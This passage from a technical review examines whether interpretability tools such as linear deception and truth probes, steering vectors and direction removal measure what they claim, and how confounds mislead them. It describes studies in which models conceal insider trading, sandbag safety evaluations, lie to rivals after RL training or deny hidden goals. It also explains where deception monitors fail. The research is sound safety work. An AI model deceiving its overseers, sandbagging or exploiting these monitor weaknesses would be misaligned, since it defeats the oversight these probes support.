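The main weakness of edits is that changing a word usually changes more than one thing about the text. Klein also tried swapping religious and sexual identities in online comments to test probes for toxicity. In a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, the swap changes the accusation as well as the group. The judges accepted only 13% of the main set of swaps, so Klein left this setting out of the main results.

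Filtering catches many bad edits but not all. When Klein deliberately added errors to accepted edits, both judges passed at most 10% of those with reversed opinions and at most 18% of those with stronger or weaker opinions. They passed between 52% and 88% of small factual changes, partly because the rules allow such changes. Two other language models later rated 12% and 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as wrong. The choice of filter also affects the results for restaurant reviews. On Qwen, the best probes had sensitivities of 0.46 to 0.89 with the accepted edits and 0.61 to 1.15 with all edits, although the ranking of the probes changed little.

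Editing a longer text gives more chances to change something unintended. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used edited transcripts, often more than 1,000 tokens long, to find out what causes a model's behaviour. A language model judge discarded about 10% of the edits because they changed several things at once.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose cancelling such side effects by rewriting every text twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, but a probe's score could take the place of the reward. Suppose a score rises by 1 when the target is present and by 0.3 when a text has no typos, and the model that does the rewriting always corrects typos:

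| Text | Target | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Absent | No | 0.3 |
| Second rewrite | Present | No | 1.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.7, which is too small. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1, because neither has typos.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score. Klein's negation edits suggest that the first condition can fail. The two models that checked them rated 24% and 28% of the edits that added a negation as wrong, well above their rates for negation edits overall. Many of these had replaced a word with a weaker phrase, such as "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary". Removing a negation tends to sharpen an opinion, so a second rewrite would not cancel the error.

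## Deception and truth probes tested on new data

Editing a text tests a probe against one known confound. Testing the probe on a different collection of texts is cruder, but it changes many features at once, including ones nobody has thought of. It is also closer to real use, because a deception monitor has to catch deception that looks unlike its training examples, and correlations from training may not hold in those new cases. Speech brain-computer interfaces face the same problem, since a decoder that relies on lip movements works for volunteers who can speak but not for the paralysed people it is meant for.

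The earlier model of activations shows which confounded probes a transfer test can detect. Suppose the confound matched the target in 90% of the training texts. The table gives the AUROC of three probes on new texts, where the match may be weaker or reversed.

| New texts in which confound and target match | Probe for target only | Probe for target and confound (a + 0.8b) | Probe for confound only |
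|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

If the confound and the target are correlated in the new data as they were in the training data, even a probe that ignores the target scores 0.84. Good transfer is reassuring only when that correlation has changed. An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, because the probe's score must then follow something negatively correlated with the target.

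### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small neural network that reads the activations near the end of a statement. They trained it on six collections of statements about subjects such as cities and animals, then tested it on scientific facts. Its accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

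A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right roughly 18% of the time, because negation turns each of its correct answers into a wrong one. The actual accuracy fell between that and the original accuracy, so negation affected the probe's scores, but unreliably. Adding the affirmative versions of the same facts to the training set, along with negated statements about companies, raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probe's earlier success on a new subject was weak evidence that it measured truth, because the original datasets contained few negations.

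Contrast-consistent search, a leading attempt to find truth without labels, presents each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both near one half. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly.

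They also showed the problem in practice by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. Without the added words, unsupervised probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla identified the sentiment of the reviews well. With them, the probes' accuracy on sentiment was 50%, and many had learned to identify the added word. In another test, the probes predicted the randomly assigned opinion of a character called Alice. The word and the opinion were more prominent in the activations than the sentiment, but they were unrelated to it, so they were not confounds in the usual sense.

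Probes trained on labelled data for the related task of predicting whether a model's answer is correct also transfer poorly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions separating right answers from wrong ones depend on the task and don't transfer to other tasks.

### From an instruction to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had much better results with deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple material, then tested them in more realistic settings, including some where the model concealed insider trading and others where it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

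One of the two training sets consisted of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios, and the other contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how such instruction pairs work. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world, and the researcher supplies the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases. That paper's version excludes the last five tokens from the probe's input, so the input might end at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest".

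Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for their deception probe on the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

False alarms are one reason for caution. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. The 1% false alarm rate also applies only to chats unrelated to deception. Natarajan and colleagues write that the original probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and they cite later work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play.

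They saw similar errors when they trained a probe with the original instructions on Gemma 2 9B. The probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. In another example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting or downplaying information. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

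The training pairs help explain these errors. The two classes differ only in the instruction, so a classifier that only counts words in the prompt could separate them perfectly. When the probe's input ends, the model has not stated anything false in either class. The probe learns to recognise a model that has been told to deceive, which may or may not resemble a model that is deceiving.

### Matching the instruction to the deception

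Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve the probes by changing the instructions. They trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three choices accounted for more than 2.7%. They then wrote separate pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten data sets:

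| Test set | Original instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The MASK benchmark pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. The single pair that did best on a few validation examples had a mean of only 0.721.

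The last column is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each data set by its score on that data set. But when they chose a pair using half of a data set, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated 16 new test sets, one for each type of deception, and the matching probe did better than the original on 12 of them.

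They argue that probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement, which would explain why instructions affect the probes' outputs much more than facts do. The results are also consistent with probes that detect the text of the prompt, because changing the instruction changes both the model's supposed intent and the text it reads.

Probes trained on part of each test set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations for those nine contained enough information to separate the classes almost perfectly. This shows only that the classes were decodable, and the probes could have relied on confounds to separate them.

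### A probe that ranks lies as truths

The AUROC of 0.374 on known facts is below chance. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the original probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie, as in the Boeing example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that shows how a probe can confuse the truth with the answer a role requires.

In this game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit, on conversations with allies only. The true bit and the required answer are always the same in those conversations, so a probe that measures either one would fit the training data. The two always differ in conversations with rivals.

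Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still decode the true bit perfectly. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had learned to hide it. The first probe's AUROC for the required answer was 0.994, because its AUROCs for the true bit and the required answer must add up to 1.

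The comparison is not quite fair because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The bit also appears explicitly in the prompt, so that probe may have decoded a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu does not claim that this ambiguity explains the failures in other papers.

Ordinary validation can't reveal the problem. Jayabahu also instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different prompts. For one prompt, a probe trained on that prompt's conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.080 on its conversations with rivals. A probe trained on ally conversations from a reference prompt scored 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Both probes were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies.

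### New styles and selected components

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the texts changed. Training on several styles fixed this, raising mean AUROC on styles absent from training to between 0.979 and 0.983 in the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models.

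This is good evidence that surface features can make a probe fail, because changing a text's style presumably doesn't change whether it is deceptive. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if it collapses when all the test texts share the new style, the style must have affected some scores more than others.

Varying the training data is a simple remedy, but it only covers the kind of variation the researcher adds. The paper also reports that probes failed to transfer between domains of deception. It rules out one possible confound, the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of uncertainty), because regressing out entropy changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

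Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove the unhelpful part of a probe without collecting more data. They trained probes on roleplaying responses from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They found the top 100 principal components of the training activations (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and trained probes that could use only some of them.

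To choose the components, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight training examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. The language model described the contrast and rated how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components that got the top observed rating twice. For comparison, they also chose components by how much each one improved the AUROC on labelled test data.

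| Test set | All activations | Chosen from descriptions | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing from descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and last columns for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. In a third test, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

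The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. Yoo and Skapars suggest that these components encode surface features of the roleplaying data. They base this on descriptions of examples and did not test it by intervening on the components. The figures in the last column come from a search through 100 components using test labels, which can find a confound shared by the training and test sets as easily as it can find deception. Holding out some test examples doesn't prevent this, because they come from the same data set as the rest. This is less of a concern for the components chosen from descriptions, because no test data was used to choose them.

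### Hearing speech and producing it

A speech brain-computer interface (BCI) must detect when its user is trying to speak. The sensorimotor cortex, where most of these devices record, also responds when a person hears speech. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, tested whether hearing speech could activate a decoder by mistake. Five people with epilepsy had electrode grids on the surface of the brain as part of their treatment. They spoke seven syllables in one task, and watched and heard a woman say them in another. The researchers trained a decoder on the speaking task to distinguish the syllables from each other and from rest.

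During the speaking task, the decoder misclassified only 0.72% of rest segments as speech. When participants were listening, it classified 36.57% of segments as their own speech, and this rate ranged from 4% to 93% across participants.

Hearing speech did not cause all of the false activations, because the decoder also detected speech in 23.34% of the pauses during the listening task, when nobody was talking. The two tasks often took place on different days, so the signals may have differed for other reasons. When Schippers and colleagues rescaled each recording using its own rest periods, the false activations fell to 21.14% during listening and 7.50% during the pauses. The difference between these two figures is a fairer measure of the effect of hearing speech.

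The participants spoke aloud, so the decoder might have learned to respond partly to the sound of their own voices. A decoder trained on silently mouthed syllables avoids this problem. After rescaling, it still classified 16.00% of listening segments as speech, compared with 5.84% of pauses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A classifier trained on the same signals from all three states offered a solution, distinguishing speaking, listening and rest with about 92% accuracy. In *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea with two people who could not speak intelligibly after a stroke. They trained the speech detector on recordings of listening and, for one participant, reading as well. A separate model then checked whether each detected event was an attempt to speak.

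Neither reading nor listening activated the system during about an hour of testing, and it still detected at least 95% of real attempts. The only false activation came from a laugh. Without the two safeguards, false activations occurred as often as every 27 seconds in one participant and every three minutes in the other.

### Reading about deception and committing it

These BCI papers do not discuss language models, but they suggest a similar worry about deception probes. A model presumably represents deception both when it reads about a swindler and when it deceives a user, so a probe might respond to both. Separating the two is harder than in the brain, because each token a model writes becomes part of the text it reads.

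The false alarms on fiction support this worry, as does the finding in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* that probes do worse once the text no longer reveals the behaviour. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. Its detectors separated deceptive from truthful responses with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 when the model was instructed to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when it deceived without being instructed to. Uninstructed cases made up just 9% of the deceptive test responses for the smaller model and 4% for the larger, so a good overall score could easily hide the failure.

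These figures suggest that the detectors relied on the instruction or its effects. But some spontaneous falsehoods may have been honest mistakes rather than deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) addressed this problem by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checking their written reasoning for those beliefs. Across 31 models, probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. Honest mistakes can't explain the drop, because the trained models' reasoning contained the beliefs they denied. However, the training may also have changed how the models represented a lie.

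The best counterevidence comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which compared a model that falsely denied having a hidden goal with one that truthfully denied having the same goal. With the models' reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, but a probe separated the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995. A probe that responded only to deception in the text could not have done this.

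Their training data may help explain the success. In most of the 163,016 conversations, a follow-up question asks the model whether it answered accurately. The first reply can be honest or deceptive, and so can the answer to the follow-up:

| First reply | "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

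In this crossed design, neither an earlier lie nor the word "yes" predicts the label if the four combinations are equally common. The last row also serves the same purpose as the listening data in Silva's speech detector, because it contains honest answers in conversations about deception.

The probe is a small transformer that combines information from many tokens and six layers, so its success does not show that a linear probe would work. The lying model, unlike the honest one, was also trained to pursue the goal, and any mention of that goal might affect its activations whether it lies or not. Comparing its denial with an honest admission of the same goal would help to show whether the probe detects the lie or the goal. However, the probe was trained on other conversations, so it is unlikely to have simply learned to recognise one of the two models, as Lin and colleagues' sandbagging detector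 had learned to recognise authors.

### One confound or several kinds of deception

A probe can fail on new data without having learned a confound. If a model represents bluffing and concealment along perpendicular directions, a perfect probe for bluffing will have an AUROC of 0.5 on concealment. Natarajan and colleagues interpret their results this way and recommend choosing a probe for each threat. But their 16 types of deception gave fewer than 16 separate signals, since the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another.

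Deception also covers more than lying. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A truth probe could miss these statements and still be working as intended.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, studied the same question without probes by training Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Transfer depended more on how similar two settings looked than on the researchers' categories of lie, which suggests the detectors had learned surface features.

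One of Hopkins and colleagues' main examples is ambiguous, however. A detector trained on false denials of an ability involving pictures made of text characters also worked when a model played chess badly on purpose. They attribute this to surface similarity, since both settings involve a claim of inability, but pretending to be unable to do something could equally be a distinct kind of deception. They also note that some of the labels may be wrong, because a model playing a role might hold different beliefs within it.

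Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the kind of deception and the form of the text independently. For example, they could collect bluffs and concealments both as multiple-choice answers and as free dialogue. If a probe trained on bluffs in dialogue worked on multiple-choice bluffs but failed on concealment in dialogue, that would suggest that the model represents the two kinds of deception differently. The opposite pattern would suggest that the probe had learned the form of the text.

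Successful transfer needs a similar check, because the training and test sets may share a confound. An instruction or a strong incentive to deceive is an obvious candidate, since researchers use both to produce deceptive examples. The most useful additional tests would be cases where a model receives an instruction to deceive but answers honestly. The Boeing reply is close to such a case, and the probe's output matched the prompt rather than the answer.

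## Steering vectors and what interventions can show

Testing a probe on new texts does not intervene on the model. Researchers can intervene by adding a direction to the model's activations and observing how its behavior changes. If adding a "truthfulness" vector makes the model's answers more truthful, the vector may represent truthfulness, but the result does not prove it.

The argument fails because many different vectors can change an output in the same way. Take one measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. A small push changes it by roughly

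change ≈ α(g · v)

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and g is the gradient, which records how sensitive the measure is to each component of the activations. If the activations have 4,096 components, a researcher can alter v in 4,095 perpendicular directions without affecting the result. For the earlier vector u + 0.8c, which mixes the target's shift u with the confound's shift c, the change is α(g · u + 0.8 g · c). The experiment measures only the sum, and the target's share of it could be zero. In the same way, a cursor that reaches its target doesn't reveal whether a brain rhythm or a forehead muscle moved it.

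Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found this kind of ambiguity in practice. Braun used seven types of prompt to make steering vectors for the same behaviours in a Llama 2 model. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. A shared component may explain their success, so one vector's success doesn't show that its whole direction represents the behaviour.

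### A repair that changed only the answer

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a steering vector that seemed to correct a model's logical errors. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model solved nearly all the entailment problems but none of the 4,957 contradictions, because it never answered "contradiction".

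The researchers computed the difference between the model's average activations on successes and on failures, and added it to the activations at a late layer. When they steered only the contradiction problems, accuracy on those problems rose from 0% to 100%, and the other problems were unaffected. But this method requires knowing which problems are contradictions, and a program with that knowledge could do just as well by printing "contradiction" for each of them.

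Yuan and Vlachos therefore applied the vector to 500 entailment problems, most of which the model could already solve. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. A vector that improved reasoning should have left the correct answers unchanged. Vectors made from failures on MNLI, a more natural data set, similarly reduced accuracy to 35.4%.

The vector picked up a preference for one answer because nearly every success was an entailment problem and nearly every failure was a contradiction. Subtracting failures from successes should then give a vector that points towards entailment, so the sign of its effect is puzzling. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the successes and failures by class, but that would be impossible for this model, which had no successes on contradictions.

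Two further tests support their diagnosis. In the first, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and adding the vector only at the answer token fixed every contradiction, while adding it only during the reasoning fixed none. In the second test, the researchers added a constant to the score of the preferred answer instead of changing the activations. On three other reasoning benchmarks, this gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector.

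Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments. However, their table for steering every problem lists 100% accuracy on contradictions and entailments combined at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and only 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used in the transfer test. If the table is right, the collapse came from steering too strongly. Even then, the weaker vector may not have improved the model's reasoning. A constant bias towards "contradiction" could also give perfect accuracy if the model already preferred "entailment" less strongly on the contradictions than on the entailments.

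### A vector that was mostly topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering makes a model work a concept, such as fishing, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

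The researchers sorted the instructions into five topic groups and made two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group. Their basic steering vector was the concept's average activation minus the average across all concepts.

| Steering vector | Training topics | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Natural mix | 0.565 |
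| Basic | Skewed | 0.306 |
| Projected, without topic labels | Skewed | 0.543 |
| Topic direction removed, with topic labels | Skewed | 0.583 |

The basic vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic accounted for 72% of its squared length. It would probably still have passed a simple test of whether steering works. Unsteered models score only about 0.16 on the full benchmark.

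With topic labels, the researchers could calculate the topic direction and subtract the vector's component along it, which restored the score completely. The other repair needs examples of other concepts but no topic labels. The researchers searched for directions along which the target concept's activations lie far from the overall average while those of the other concepts stay close to it. A weight r sets how much the second condition matters. Projecting the basic vector onto these directions lowered its cosine with the topic direction to 0.071.

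This projection can remove a confound only if the confound also appears among the other concepts. The earlier model of activations, where the target adds a and the confound adds b, shows why. Suppose 90% of the target texts contain the confound, there are many other concepts, and the projection keeps a single direction. Up to an overall scale, the vector changes as follows:

| Other texts with the confound | Weight r | Before projection | After projection |
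|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | a + 0.7b | a + 0.67b |
| 20% | 10 | a + 0.7b | a + 0.31b |
| 20% | 50 | a + 0.7b | a + 0.08b |
| None | Any | a + 0.9b | a + 0.95b |

In the last row, the confound occurs only with the target, so the method treats it as part of the concept. Everyday topics are easier for the method to remove because they occur with many concepts. It would not remove a phrase that appears only in the prompts for one concept.

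### Random directions and confound-only vectors

A common control adds random vectors of the same size as the steering vector. If they change the behaviour as much as the steering vector does, its effect may be due to general disruption. If only the steering vector changes the behaviour, the model is responding to something specific in it, which could still be a confound.

A steering vector can also easily have a larger effect than a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±1/64 with the gradient g, so a vector with a cosine of only 0.1 would have about six times the effect of a typical random direction.

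Yuan and Vlachos's results show how little a random-vector control can rule out. Random vectors did not change the model's answers, but a vector computed after shuffling the success and failure labels "fixed" every contradiction. The researchers attribute this to the link between success and answer class, but shuffling breaks that link on average. More likely, the shuffled groups differed by chance, mostly along directions where activations vary a lot, such as the one separating the two answers. The researchers then scaled this small difference up to full size. Its sign would depend on chance, so results from many shuffles would be more informative. A shuffled-label vector is still a harder control to beat than a random direction, because it comes from the same data as the real steering vector.

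Steering interventions have to be matched in size relative to the length of the activations they change. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that the usual unscaled vectors shifted activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the model, which helped create a false impression that larger models are easier to steer. The paper also proposes a stricter test with a second concept. A "Paris" vector must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a "Tokyo" vector must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. Between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed in five models with up to 14 billion parameters. The comparison cancels anything the two vectors share, such as a general association with cities, but a vector that represented France rather than Paris could still pass.

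A researcher can test whether a confound could explain a steering effect by steering with a vector made from the confound alone, which is the closest counterpart to decoding speech from lip electrodes. To check a test-awareness vector, for example, they could compute a second vector from ordinary requests with and without multiple-choice layout. If this layout vector changed the model's behaviour in the same way, layout would be enough to explain the original effect, although the original vector might still work through test awareness. If the layout vector did nothing, layout would be a less likely explanation, provided the vector could change something that should depend on layout, such as the format of the answer. Without that positive control, the researcher couldn't rule out that the vector was too weak or in the wrong layer. Yuan and Vlachos's constant bias is also a confound-only test,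 but it is applied to the output instead of the activations.

### Effects on unrelated outputs

A steering vector applied strongly enough changes many things besides the intended behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compared steering vectors with their side effects held equal. They measured how far each vector shifted the model's next-token predictions after neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then adjusted the vectors' strengths until these shifts matched, so that no vector could appear more effective just by disturbing the model more.

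Large side effects on neutral text suggest that general disruption may have caused a change in behaviour. Small side effects make that less likely, but they don't show that the vector is specific to its target. Yuan and Vlachos point out that most unrelated tasks never call for the answer "contradiction", so a bias towards that answer would go unnoticed. Side effects are most informative on a related task where the target and the suspected confound predict different results.

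Steering toward one concept can have side effects that involve others. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite a "happiness" vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, and a vector for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse. They take these effects as signs that the vectors combine several concepts. That is plausible, but a vector that represents only happiness could have the same effect if a "happy" model really is more compliant. Removing other concepts from the vector would not help in that case.

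Hiramatsu and colleagues provide evidence that some steering vectors combine several directions. They split the vector between unsafe and safe responses into component directions and found that some were related to refusing requests. Removing these components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

### Removing a direction

A researcher can also delete a direction and see what the model can no longer do. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts individual words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no new probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with its performance after deleting the same number of random directions.

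| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. It could see the words it was predicting, which made the task easy.

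Deleting part of speech did far more damage than the random deletion, so BERT used something in those directions. It could have been a property correlated with part of speech, which the deletion also removes. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final steps. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for part of speech, so losing that property was enough to explain the damage. It recovered to only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that deletion had removed other information as well. The part-of-speech deletion may also have removed other information, because 97.3% is higher than the original accuracy. The labels therefore helped with words that BERT had got wrong before, and this could mask other losses.

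The probes could easily detect phrase boundaries, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. BERT may not have used it, or, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, may have used it at an earlier layer. The result also depends on the task. When BERT could not see the word it had to predict, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. As with linear concept erasure, a non-linear trace of the information could also survive.

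Adding a direction to a model's activations may fail to improve its performance even when deleting that direction harms it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes could decode a language model's failures on medical questions, but steering did not correct them. Erasing the probed information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, a drop specific to that direction. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a direction, because performance may depend on the information without improving when more is added.

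### Readable directions that do not steer

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared probing and steering in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. At every size, a probe could detect the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. But adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage. It significantly shifted the answers the wrong way in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the right way in one. Chance alone should produce about two significant results among 48.

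Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it affects behaviour, and that probes could therefore serve as early-warning sensors. The second conclusion is doubtful. At the start, the largest model's own answers barely separated the two classes, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe that scores 0.99 on such a model may be detecting something obvious in the text, just as probes can succeed on untrained networks. The null results are also less precise in large models, where a typical random direction changed the answers about as much as the largest effect Xun observed, or more. However, the effects stayed flat at higher strengths, so the null results probably did not occur because the steering was too weak.

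Another explanation is that Xun steered with the probe's weights. The two-channel example from Haufe and colleagues showed that the best direction for reading a signal need not be the best one for changing it.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this idea, citing Haufe and colleagues. They started from the difference of class means and adjusted it to different degrees for how activations vary within each class. A stronger adjustment moves it towards the weights of a linear discriminant. They used each resulting direction to detect and steer truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, though, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the plain difference of means. This advantage shrank or disappeared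 when they used the same kind of text for both tests.

These results suggest that even when a model uses a concept, steering along a readable direction often fails because steering requires a different direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supports this view. It restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, and the probes largely kept their ability to detect the concepts. But a direction that steers better does not necessarily isolate the concept better, since part of the advantage of the difference of means could come from a confound it contains.

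In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and had it judge statements "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked these features twice, once by how closely they matched the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing shared features reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

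The shared features were bound to do well, because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The 1% for random features is a low baseline, because most features are inactive on any given text and removing them changes almost nothing. Matching the amount of activation removed would be fairer than matching the number of features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a clearer separation. Removing features that mattered only to a probe changed none of a small Llama model's top predictions, while removing features that mattered only to the output changed all of them and barely changed the probe's score.

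### A cause with the wrong name

An EEG researcher who finds a rhythm that accompanies a movement can't use the scalp electrodes to add that rhythm to the brain and see whether the person moves. In a language model, researchers can change any activation, so they can add a direction with one line of arithmetic and see whether the output changes. If it does, and equally large control directions don't have the same effect, the model responds to that direction, but the researchers may still have mislabeled it.

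The shared features in the study by Tiwari and colleagues affected the model's answers. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, but did not make the answers more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues think that the features encode evidence that a statement is true, so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False". The same pattern would appear if the features encoded a bias towards the word "True", much as Yuan and Vlachos's vector encoded a bias towards "contradiction".

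Comparing the effects on true and false statements can help distinguish the two explanations. Features that represent truth should be most active on true statements, so removing them should mainly affect answers to those statements. If the features instead represent a preference for the word "True", removing them should affect answers to false statements just as much. It would also help to have the model answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", or choose between lettered options that swap places, because a preference for one word should not carry over to the new answers.
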